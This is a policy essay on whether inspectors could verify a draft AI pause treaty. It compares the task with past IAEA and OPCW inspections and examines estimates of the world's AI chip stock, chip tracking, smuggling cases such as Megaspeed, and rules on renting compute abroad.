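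By September 1993, after 22 inspection missions and a review of many thousands of records, the team had explained much of the pilot plant's discrepancy. For example, technical reports from the plant's lifetime described chemical losses peculiar to its process. The discrepancy at the larger plant was still unresolved. The IAEA had given it lower priority because that plant was designed for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA wrote in *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) that "it is reasonable to conclude" that the amounts of highly enriched uranium the pilot plant could have produced "are consistent with the amounts declared in the initial report". It also wrote that it was "not in possession of any information suggesting the existence of any undeclared facilities".

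That took 22 months in a country with a cooperative government and two enrichment plants. If inspectors needed as long to check whether the chip register in the draft pause treaty was complete, then for well over a year they could vouch only for the chips listed on it, which is enough time for several large training runs.

### What the South African inventory left out

On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. It had built six, plus the uranium core of a seventh. Six months earlier, the IAEA team had reported "no evidence that the inventory of nuclear material" was incomplete.

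The earlier finding was still technically correct. Workers had melted down the bombs' uranium and finished returning it to the Atomic Energy Corporation, which ran the enrichment plants, ten days before the safeguards agreement took effect. The inventory could therefore list all the material without showing that it had been used in bombs. A declaration is complete only relative to what it is required to contain. Similarly, a state could declare every chip without disclosing anything about the models it had trained on them, unless the treaty also required that.

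Acting on information it had received, the team asked in 1992 to see Vastrap, a military range in the Kalahari Desert. There it saw a corrugated-metal building with a large concrete ramp on the floor and found no evidence that anyone had tested nuclear devices. This finding was also accurate. South Africa had sunk two shafts for nuclear tests at Vastrap in the 1970s but abandoned the site without conducting a test.

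After the announcement, inspectors audited the transfers of weapons-grade uranium between the corporation and Armscor, the state arms company that had built most of the bombs. IAEA staff concluded that Armscor had returned all of it. That finding was firm because weapons-grade uranium was the one material its owners had always counted carefully. But South Africa had destroyed most of its classified weapon documents in the week before de Klerk's speech, and staff had never recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the experimental devices, because they regarded it as ordinary metal.

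The agency examined North Korea's first declaration in a similar way at about the same time. Hooper wrote that the government cooperated well at first, then less and less as problems emerged. In 2003 the agency still could not determine whether the declaration was complete.

### Syria: knowing that something is missing

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a nerve-agent attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than a thousand people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, and an international operation removed and destroyed them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared. The declaration was useful for the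 chemicals and facilities it covered.

From 2014 an OPCW team questioned Syrian officials about possible omissions from the country's chemical weapons declaration. Bashar al-Assad's government amended the declaration more than once, but the inspectors could resolve only seven of the 26 issues they raised. The other 19, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), involved possibly large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. The plainest evidence of an omission was that chemical attacks continued in 2017, three years after the declared chemicals had left the country. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used in three of those attacks. Syria did not, and in 2021 it lost its voting rights in the OPCW.

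The inspectors could state firmly that Syria's declaration was incomplete, because a single contradiction was enough to show this. They could not say what was missing or where it was without access that Assad's government refused to give them.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government promised to cooperate. By March 2026 the OPCW had information that more than 100 places beyond the 26 declared ones might have been involved in the programme. Its staff had visited more than 20 of them and received about 50,000 pages of documents. At least four of the places might belong on the declaration, which the OPCW said still "cannot be considered as accurate and complete". The Syrian army was also investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared, so the government's cooperation did not guarantee that anyone knew where everything was.

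In May 2026 an OPCW team found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions in Syria (Guldogan, 2026, *UN hails major breakthrough in efforts to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons legacy*). They were around Hama, Homs and Latakia, and some resembled the weapons used at Ghouta and in the 2017 attacks, according to cash.ch's *Zahlreiche Chemiewaffenbestände in Syrien entdeckt*. In June Syria's new government added a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions to the country's declaration. In August it destroyed 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction the OPCW had verified since 2014 (Hindustan Times, *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*).

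Russia's delegate to the Security Council questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame for the finds, according to UN News' *Syria*, while France's delegate thought the hidden programme was only beginning to come to light. Inspectors were still searching in early November, when they identified what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026).

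The OPCW's suspicions about Syria had been justified since 2014, but it took a change of government for inspectors to get to the weapons. A pause treaty could not count on such a change.

### Why "no indication" is weaker than "there is none"

By 1998 the IAEA had carried out almost 1,500 monitoring inspections in Iraq, most of them unannounced. It found "no indications" that Iraq still had nuclear weapons or the practical means to make them. Some press reports took this to mean that Iraq had neither. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, objected in an article for the IAEA that "'no indication' is not the same as 'no existence'". The agency was reporting the result of its search, without claiming that nothing remained anywhere in the country.

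Inspectors in Iraq before 1991 had also found no indication of a weapons programme, but they had little chance of finding one. By the formula given earlier, if a search has a one-in-twenty chance of detecting a programme that exists, finding nothing lowers a suspicion of 20 per cent only to 19 per cent.

Inspectors are more likely to find large things than small ones. In *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1998), the IAEA reported no indication that Iraq could still produce weapon-usable material in practically significant amounts. This finding carried weight because such production requires plants, and inspectors had been searching for seven years. But the agency declined to give absolute assurance about "readily concealable items" such as centrifuge parts and copies of documents. It also could not guarantee that it would detect a small group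 of centrifuges or weapon studies done on a computer.

After the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, search teams found no revived nuclear programme. But an Iraqi scientist, Mahdi Obeidi, handed over centrifuge parts and drawings that had been buried in his Baghdad garden for twelve years.

A finding of this kind also goes out of date. Iraq interrupted the monitoring for about three weeks in the autumn of 1997, and the inspectors then needed ten days and 49 inspections and surveys to re-establish what they had known before. Such gaps would be harder to tolerate with chips, because in three weeks the 10,000-chip example cluster could complete a training run about seven times the draft treaty's cap. In August 1998 Iraq limited inspectors to the sites it routinely declared, and the IAEA told the Security Council that it could offer much less assurance than before. Without access, inspectors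 may be unable to make even the simpler finding that declared material is where it should be. In June 2026 Australia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna noted with concern that the IAEA could draw no conclusion about previously declared material at key Iranian facilities, including highly enriched uranium.

### How far the comparison holds for chips

Uranium work leaves physical traces. The agency's surveys of Iraq's rivers and lakes were sensitive enough to detect radioactive substances from ordinary hospital use. Chips emit no radiation and leave no residue that an inspector could swab. While they run, they draw power and give off heat, which may help someone find the building, but once they are removed, the empty hall does not show that they were there.

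AI differs most from nuclear weapons in how well inspectors could verify past activity. South Africa's plants produced depleted uranium with every kilogram they enriched, so inspectors could check the written records against that material. A training run leaves only a model file, which people can copy or delete, and logs, which they can edit. Inspectors could confirm from old electricity bills that a data centre had been busy, but Kimpson and colleagues' results suggest that they could seldom determine what it had been doing. They might therefore establish that a state had declared all its chips but be unable to tell whether it had declared all its models. South Africa's papers survived by luck, so a treaty meant to allow even a partial reconstruction of past training would have to order companies to preserve purchase records and job logs from the day of signature.

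Chips are easier to verify in other respects. Counting them at a known site avoids the measurement errors that affected the uranium balances. The larger advantage is that inspectors could get a total from a source other than the declaring state. South Africa mined uranium at home and enriched it in plants of its own design, so most of the figures in the balance came from the government under examination. It also refused to name its foreign suppliers, and the inspectors never saw the shipping papers for the imports. Most advanced AI chips come from TSMC's factories, which are abroad for most states, so inspectors could start from the manufacturers' and sellers' records if they were given them. They might still be unable to trace the chips from the factory to their present owners, which is a separate and difficult problem.

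Scale also matters, because inspectors in Iraq could be confident about industrial plants but not about boxes of parts. What Baker and colleagues call a large violation would involve thousands of chips, which is closer in scale to a plant than to a box. But a building full of servers looks much like any other data centre, whereas few harmless facilities resemble an enrichment plant.

Finally, highly enriched uranium hidden in 1980 would still work in a bomb today, but a hidden stock of chips falls behind as manufacturers bring out faster ones, so a gap in the count should matter less each year. This advantage depends on chips continuing to improve, which a pause might prevent. If chip development slowed, the hidden stock would stay useful relative to newer chips, and better training methods would make it more useful. Suppose that a tenth of the hidden chips failed each year while training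 methods kept up the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues assume. After five years, 59 per cent of the chips would still work, and with the new methods they could do as much as a stock about 140 times the size of the original could with the old methods.

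## Counting the world's AI chips

There is no official total of the world's AI chips that inspectors could compare with a state's register. Chip companies seldom disclose exact sales, so the most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases of AI chip sales, chip owners and large data centres. Epoch AI built these databases from mostly public information to study the industry, and a treaty body with legal powers could do better. But Epoch AI's work shows roughly how accurate a count can be today and where it goes wrong.

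### From revenue to chips

The estimate for Nvidia, the largest seller, starts from the revenue it reports every quarter from AI computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales explains how analysts split this revenue among chip models, relying mostly on what Nvidia tells investors, and divide each part by an estimated price. For July to September 2025, they arrive at about 541,000 B300s, then Nvidia's newest model, at roughly $43,000 each, or $23 billion in all. But the price may have been anywhere from $38,000 to $49,000, so the same revenue could have come from anywhere between 475,000 and 612,000 chips.

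Epoch AI's model can be checked against figures that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave later. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped four million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and three million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting China. The model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, a total only 2 per cent lower. Huang's numbers look rounded. But a Blackwell chip is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so in H100-equivalents the model's total was about 7 per cent lower, a difference of more than 800,000.

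Epoch AI is most confident in its figures for Nvidia. It estimates Google's chips from the revenue of Broadcom, which manages their production, and an estimate of what each chip costs to make. It is least confident in its figures for Amazon, which rest on indirect evidence and a few analysts' reports. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the database's 90 per cent intervals (ranges that should contain the true value nine times in ten) span about a factor of two.

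### What the figure of 20.2 million counts

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines whether inspectors could enforce a treaty on AI hardware. It uses a world total of 20.2 million "frontier AI chips", taken from Epoch AI, and attributes 1.12 million of them to China. The unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents. By Epoch AI's sales table, Huawei's chips and Nvidia's special models for China came to about three million physical chips by late 2025, but most of these were slow. The 1.5 million H20s among them count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, and the full three million count as about 1.09 million, close to the paper's figure. Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, quoting the New York Times, likewise gives Chinese companies about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

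Physical chips and H100-equivalents are easy to confuse because their world totals happen to be similar. The entries in Epoch AI's table, which stops partway through the last quarter of 2025, add up to 20.7 million physical chips and 18.1 million H100-equivalents. But an inspector searching for 100,000 missing H100-equivalents could be looking for 40,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 670,000 H20s, and the H20s would be much harder to hide.

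The conversion also depends on what the chips are for. Epoch AI compares their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, a measure that suits training. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's stock grew 2.6-fold by that measure in the year to mid-2026, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Much of the difference comes from memory and the links between chips. In the model behind the 4.6-fold figure, one Nvidia GB300 can do as much agent work as eight H200s, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the findings.

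The figure of 20.2 million describes the end of 2025, so it was also out of date when Koopmanschap and Barten published it in July 2026. Epoch AI's table implies that companies had sold about 12.6 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025. Growth of 2.6-fold over the next year gives roughly 33 million by mid-2026. Sales have continued to climb, and in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom alone shipped Google chips equivalent to two million H100s.

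### Known owners and known addresses

Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a named company. The rest are the 1.12 million in China and 3.36 million listed under "other". Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would identify the owners of many of these chips and leave about a million unexplained, though they also give a wider range of hundreds of thousands to millions.

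That estimate reflects gaps in public knowledge more than concealment. In Epoch AI's *FAQ*, "other" covers smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, businesses that buy their own hardware, government-supported projects and national laboratories. Few of them have any reason to hide, and the sellers' invoices would presumably name most of them. But inspectors need to know where the chips are, and invoices only identify the buyer. Epoch AI's ownership data don't record which country a chip is in either.

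Epoch AI's map of data centres gives their locations. Analysts find sites through news reports, building permits and satellite images, estimate each site's power from its cooling equipment, and convert that into chips. Koopmanschap and Barten reported that the mapped sites held 15 per cent of the world's total, but that figure is old. By September 2026 the map covered an estimated 44 per cent of global AI compute across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and by 3 December it covered 46 per cent. The increase suggests that much of the earlier gap came from limited effort to find sites. But Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres gives a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent for the share covered, so between 21 and 70 per cent of the world's running AI chips may be at sites that are not on the map.

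### The balance

A verifier could combine a production total with a count at known sites:

opening stock + production − chips destroyed or retired − chips verified in place = unaccounted remainder.

The opening stock is every chip that existed when the count began, and production is every chip made since. The balance for a single state must also include imports and exports, but these cancel out for the whole world, so smuggling changes who holds a chip without changing the total.

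The opening stock is probably the least certain term, because analysts have to reconstruct it from past sales, which brings in all the errors in prices and product shares. Epoch AI's data start in 2022 for Nvidia and Google and in 2024 for most others. The data leave out smaller manufacturers, and the headline figures omit chips that Nvidia and its competitors have made but not sold.

Production is easier to measure, provided everyone counts the same thing. The Blackwell total Huang announced was six million because he counted dies, the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer, and each finished Blackwell chip contains two. An inspector who compared one company's dies with another's finished chips would wrongly conclude that half the stock was missing.

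Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its count. This makes sense for studying growth, since old chips are a small part of a fast-growing stock, but a verifier could not ignore them. Nvidia and Google sold about 1.6 million H100-equivalents in 2022 and 2023, and such chips probably last three to six years. If owners had scrapped a quarter of them and kept no proof, a verifier could not tell whether those 400,000 H100-equivalents had been destroyed or hidden.

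Inspectors can reduce the error at each site by checking more of the chips installed there. The larger difficulty is that many chips are not installed anywhere on a given day. The Epoch AI article *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 but only 16 million were running, assuming a three-month delay between sale and operation. The other four million would have been in crates, at server assemblers or in unfinished data halls. An operator could also hide missing chips by moving others from one site to another between visits, so that inspectors count them twice.

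The remainder is a small difference between very large numbers, so modest errors can exceed it. Suppose inspectors begin with 20.2 million H100-equivalents, add 12.8 million for new production, subtract half a million for retired chips and verify 32.2 million in place. The remainder is 300,000. Suppose also that the starting stock and new production are each uncertain by 1 per cent, the retirements by 20 per cent and the verified chips by 0.1 per cent. The combined error is about 260,000 if these errors are independent and about 460,000 if they all shift the remainder in the same direction, so the inspectors could not tell whether 300,000 H100-equivalents were missing or none were.

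### Why some errors don't average out

Imagine that inspectors count 1,000 sites with 20,200 chips each, and that they are typically wrong by 1 per cent, or 202 chips, at every site. If the mistakes are random, some counts are too high and others too low, and most of the error cancels. The typical error in the total is

202 × √1,000 ≈ 6,400 chips,

or 0.03 per cent of 20.2 million. A systematic error has the same cause everywhere and so pushes every count in the same direction. If every count is 1 per cent too high, the total is too high by 202,000, and visiting more sites does nothing to reduce it.

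Most errors in the sales estimates are of this second kind. If the assumed price of a B300 is too high, it is too high for every B300 that Nvidia sold at the time. A second method can help only if it doesn't share the first one's mistakes or make others that happen to offset them.

Two estimates of China's computing power came close to such an independent check. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria added up the chips that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled, made at home or rented abroad, and got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. In a companion article, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino reached the same figure from the demand for AI services. They compared results only after both had finished. Even so, Corvino thought they might both be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out. His figure depends on the share of China's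 chips that are busy at any moment, which he put at 20 per cent, with a range of 10 to 30. That range alone gives totals from 1.9 million to 5.6 million. ChinaTalk claimed only to be accurate to within a factor of ten.

Even an error of 1 per cent, which would be excellent by these standards, amounts to 202,000 H100-equivalents on a stock of 20.2 million. That is enough for two clusters of 100,000. Running together at 40 per cent of peak speed, the two clusters would reach the draft treaty's cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about three and a half hours.

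The same percentage hides more chips as the stock grows:

| Date | World stock, in H100-equivalents | 1 per cent of it | Clusters of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 20.2 million | 202,000 | 2 |
| Mid-2026 | about 33 million | 330,000 | 3 |
| End of 2028, if growth continues | about 200 million | 2 million | 20 |

The last row uses a projection from *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues. The projection is probably too low, because it uses a total of 20 million for mid-2026. Starting from 33 million instead, and keeping their assumption that the total doubles every nine months, gives about 330 million. A pause would presumably hold production down, so these figures mainly show what negotiators lose by waiting.

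### Tracking chips from the factory

Inspectors have a much better chance of counting chips that have not yet been made. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC, the main manufacturer, also dominates the packaging that joins advanced chips to their memory. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory these chips use. Inspectors could therefore compare records from different companies. If the memory makers had shipped enough for 1.1 million chips and the packaging plants reported one million, inspectors would ask to see 100,000 faulty units. A manufacturer diverting that many chips would have to make its records match its suppliers'.

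Someone also has to check the chip factories' own records. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and found that seven included a register of chip locations, but only three included inspections at chip factories.

If inspectors had a list of the serial numbers of every chip that left the factory, they would no longer need to estimate prices or revenue. They would match the list against the chips they found at declared sites, and could then question the last recorded holder of each missing chip. A secret key that the manufacturer sets inside the chip is harder to fake than a printed label, because the chip can use the key to answer a random challenge without revealing the key itself.

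A chain of custody from the factory to the data centre would require sender and recipient to sign for the same serial numbers at every handover. Server assemblers need particular attention because they are often the chip company's immediate customer. The company books a sale when it delivers to them, so its records may not show where the finished servers went.

After a chip is installed, a location check could confirm that it is still roughly where its owner reported it. A trusted computer nearby sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply within two milliseconds puts the chip no more than about 200 kilometres away. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the signal could travel only 300 kilometres each way. An owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the reply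 arrive early. The check can therefore show that a chip has not left a region, though it can't identify the building.

Location checks help inspectors keep track of chips they have already counted, and if a listed chip fails to respond, they have a reason to visit. The checks cannot reveal a hidden chip that was never listed, because it would not respond.

Koopmanschap and Barten think such tracking would be sufficient today if states also refused to transfer chips to anyone outside the system and halted production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor. Thieves could still take chips in transit, which becomes more worrying as fewer chips are needed for a violation. But Koopmanschap and Barten see no particular cluster size at which the approach stops working.

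### Chips already sold

If tracking works from the day a treaty starts, the number of untracked chips would stop growing, and inspectors would have to solve the problem of finding them only once. If 1 per cent of the mid-2026 stock remained untracked, that would be 330,000 H100-equivalents, or less than 0.2 per cent of the total once it reached 200 million. Those chips would still provide the same computing power, except for any that broke down.

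Manufacturers' old records could supply many of the missing serial numbers and the names of first buyers, but chips become harder to trace with every resale, repair and bankruptcy. Even if inspectors had serial numbers for all 20.7 million physical chips in Epoch AI's table and could match 99.5 per cent of them, they would still have about 100,000 to investigate one by one. Most of these would probably be unaccounted for because of poor paperwork.

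Governments could shrink that list by offering to buy any unregistered chip, perhaps with a promise not to prosecute the seller. At $25,000 each, about what Nvidia earned on average for a Hopper chip, 200,000 H100s would cost $5 billion. The offer would appeal to resellers, failed start-ups and companies with spare hardware in storage. A government running a secret project would ignore it, but buying up other owners' chips would make the rest easier to investigate.

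Scher and colleagues devote an appendix of their draft treaty to finding existing chips. They would have intelligence agencies and police forces combine supply-chain records and compulsory reporting with public sources, electricity data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are visits to places that a state has not declared. Only the supply-chain records and compulsory reporting produce a count. The other methods are ways to find buildings, or people who know about them, so they could uncover chips missing from sellers' records. The draft needs both kinds of method because these searches cannot show how many chips remain undiscovered.

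### Chips made in China

Chinese factories make the balance less reliable because their records belong to companies inside one of the states that inspectors would most need to check. The uranium South Africa produced itself posed the same problem. For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on outside analysts, and its table gives the same estimate of 150,000 Ascend 910C chips, with a range of 125,000 to 175,000, for every quarter of 2025. Because all four entries rest on the same assumption, any error is likely to be in the same direction all year, and the true total could be anywhere from 500,000 to 700,000. Each of these chips is about three-quarters as fast as an H100. Epoch AI warns readers not to take its range too literally.

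The three memory makers that Koopmanschap and Barten list are all foreign, so their sales to China would put an upper limit on how many chips Chinese companies could have built with imported memory. Stockpiles make that limit less certain, and it doesn't cover chips built with any suitable memory that China makes for itself. Inspectors would need the same access to Chinese factories as they had at TSMC in Taiwan to get a firm figure, which the Chinese government might find hard to accept.

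### The case that a count is feasible

Concentrated ownership is a good argument for optimism about counting AI chips. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. All five are American and keep detailed accounts. If they opened their inventories, inspectors could list most of the world's chips quickly. Epoch AI, which has no legal power to demand records, traced more than three-quarters of the stock to named companies, so governments that could compel sellers to hand over invoices should get much further. If tracking new chips failed, governments could stop production at a handful of factories.

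Concentrated ownership gives inspectors little help with the chips outside the five companies, which are the hardest to track. If those companies still held 71 per cent in mid-2026, everyone else had about 9.6 million H100-equivalents, spread among cloud start-ups, universities, governments and Chinese companies. To leave fewer than 100,000 of these unaccounted for, inspectors would have to trace 99 per cent of them. To rule out a single missing cluster of 10,000, they would need a world total accurate to 0.03 per cent, which is far more precise than any estimate based on revenue will be.

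Counting serial numbers might account for the world's AI chips, but the conditions are demanding. Chip and memory makers would have to release complete records going back to about 2022, and inspectors would need enough access to cross-check them. China would have to open its factories to inspectors. Owners would have to prove what they had scrapped, and every reseller would have to show where its chips went. The largest companies' records are probably good enough already. Old resales and disposals would be the hardest to trace, because many owners had no reason to record what happened to each chip.

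## Chips and rented computing in third countries

Old resales are hard to trace even when nobody hides them. The best evidence about hidden resales comes from American export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export its most advanced AI chips to China, and it normally refuses to grant one. Officials, researchers and journalists have been trying to work out how many chips reached China anyway through other countries. This is called diversion, the movement of chips from a permitted or recorded holder to an unrecorded one.

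### Documented cases

In September 2026 C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, published *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (C4ADS 2026), based on Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. In procurement contracts dated from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026, the group found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each, often as one item in a large order. One state-owned institute bought four Nvidia A100s from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

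A contract is good evidence that an institution bought a chip, but it doesn't show when the chip entered China. Grunewald and Fist (2025) note in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that Chinese buyers could have stockpiled A100s before the 2022 ban.

Trade data are more direct evidence of diversion. C4ADS identified 50 shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China. At $25,000 a chip, that is around 540 chips. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips named in the available documents.

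Criminal cases involve far more chips, but the largest remain unproven. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists the main cases. A plea deal in a case involving the company Hao Global indicates that 1,776 H100s probably reached China. In a much bigger case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million worth arrived in China, though it also describes most of the servers as diverted there.

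### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS. Epoch AI cites press reports that this hardware included at least 136,000 chips, of which Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so, mostly newer models, would have the computing power of roughly 111,000 H100s.

This gap concerns a single company, Megaspeed, and has several possible explanations. Smugglers may have taken the chips to China. Megaspeed may have resold some of them legally, or the chips may have been counted differently in the two lists. Some could have been in storage. A letter from Senator Cotton's office cites a report that American officials found chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

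It is also unclear who controls the company. Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026). In 2023 its shares passed to a company in the British Virgin Islands and then to one owned by Singaporean businessman James Tan. An employee later told Culper Research, which bets on falling share prices, that a previous owner was still in charge. Daily Sabah's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at center of Nvidia crisis* reported that Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary lent Megaspeed money in 2024 and that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary pledged its entire business as collateral. C4ADS thinks the ultimate owners may have ties to China.

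Megaspeed says it runs a lawful business and complies with American export controls, and that the claims about it lack verifiable evidence. On 12 November 2026 it announced that it had hired an American law firm to inventory its chips but did not disclose how many it owned, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, and its agents visited the company with Singaporean police in June 2025. The Justice Department now leads a criminal inquiry but has disclosed no charges, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. On 23 November 2026 Commerce added Megaspeed and six linked companies to its Entity List, so they need a licence for American goods and will probably not get one. The order cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not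 find that any occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) pointed out. Alibaba denies that its subsidiary, one of the six linked companies, ever diverted chips.

Singapore is investigating possible false declarations about server purchases. It also investigated Megaspeed's former chief executive and found insufficient evidence of a crime. Malaysia is checking whether the local subsidiary re-exported any hardware, and its prime minister says there is no evidence that it did.

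The evidence in these cases differs a great deal in strength:

| Evidence | Quantity | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese procurement contracts | 56 chips | Documented purchases, but the date of entry into China is unknown |
| Southeast Asian trade data | 50 shipments, $13.4 million | Documented by C4ADS from trade records |
| Hao Global | 1,776 chips | Plea deal |
| Supermicro employees | $2.5 billion of hardware, about 80,000 chips | Indictment |
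| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips | Gap between two counts, with no charges |

### From known cases to a total

The confirmed cases add up to a minimum for the number of chips diverted, and the true total depends on how much smuggling investigators miss. For example, 100,000 confirmed chips would mean a total of 125,000 if investigators detect 80 per cent of the trade, but a million if they detect 10 per cent.

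Epoch AI uses almost exactly this range of detection rates, with a middle value of 25 per cent. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so its analysts drew on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. They also estimated smuggling by multiplying the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell. The method based on detection rates gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and the one based on dealers gave about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

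Other estimates are broadly similar. Grunewald and Fist put smuggling in 2024 alone at about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. But Zakaria started from Grunewald and Fist's figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of their method for its grey-market estimate, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

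The allegations that Epoch AI collected add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Its analysts treat this sum as neither a lower nor an upper bound, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, while other smuggling goes unreported. They are still almost certain that the true figure is higher. The contracts and shipments that C4ADS identified provide a much more reliable lower bound, but they cover only about 600 chips, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's central estimate.

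Actual chip smuggling is probably much greater than known smuggling. According to Grunewald and Fist, the Commerce Department has six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, and reportedly cannot investigate inside China. Chip companies often don't know where their products end up.

According to Epoch AI, China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and its own production by the end of 2025. Because of this uncertainty, a treaty inspector checking a Chinese register for that date would not know whether to expect 1.5 million or 2.8 million.

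### Renting chips abroad

Even if Megaspeed can produce every chip for inspection, investigators will still want to know who has been using them. The company rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese firms, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). A customer sends data and software over the internet, runs a job and downloads the result. No chip crosses a border, so customs records would not reveal the customer, and a location check would find every chip where it should be.

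A data center, the owner of its chips and the customer renting them can fall under three different jurisdictions. If the data center is in Malaysia, the owner in Singapore and the customer in China, Malaysian officials can enter the building and Singaporean officials can demand the owner's books, but only Chinese officials can readily question the customer's staff.

For several years this kind of rental appeared to be legal. An October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not state whether that covered renting out the chips' computing power. As a result, demand moved to data centres in neighbouring countries, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). By February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described remote access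 as an easy way around the chip controls. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates exclude rented compute, whereas ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million for China included it.

The United States changed its position in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that the supplier knows will give companies from China and certain other countries a large amount of computing power. The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad if their owner later starts serving such companies. Data centres already serving them have 90 days to get a licence. A supplier also needs a licence if the data centre will train models for these companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing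 Power* (2026). Otherwise a company could have the finished model sent to it instead of renting chips.

The American rule's threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is too high for the draft pause treaty, which would monitor clusters of more than 16 H100s. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 750 H100s would reach the treaty's cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 39 days. The American rule adds up chips across linked data centres, but a treaty would need to add up all the chips a customer rents, including those from unrelated companies.

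The rule may also face a legal challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had advised that export rules did not cover computing power provided as a service, and it had supported a bill to extend them. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it had not become law when the rule came out. The bureau now says that the 2023 rule covered rentals all along. A treaty should avoid this kind of dispute by defining a party's compute to include whatever its companies and agencies rent abroad.

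### What a cloud provider knows

A cloud provider knows who pays the bill, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers could use these records and basic technical data on how the hardware is running to measure how much computing a customer uses and probably recognise large training runs. Without access to the customer's code and data, a provider can't confirm what data a model was trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

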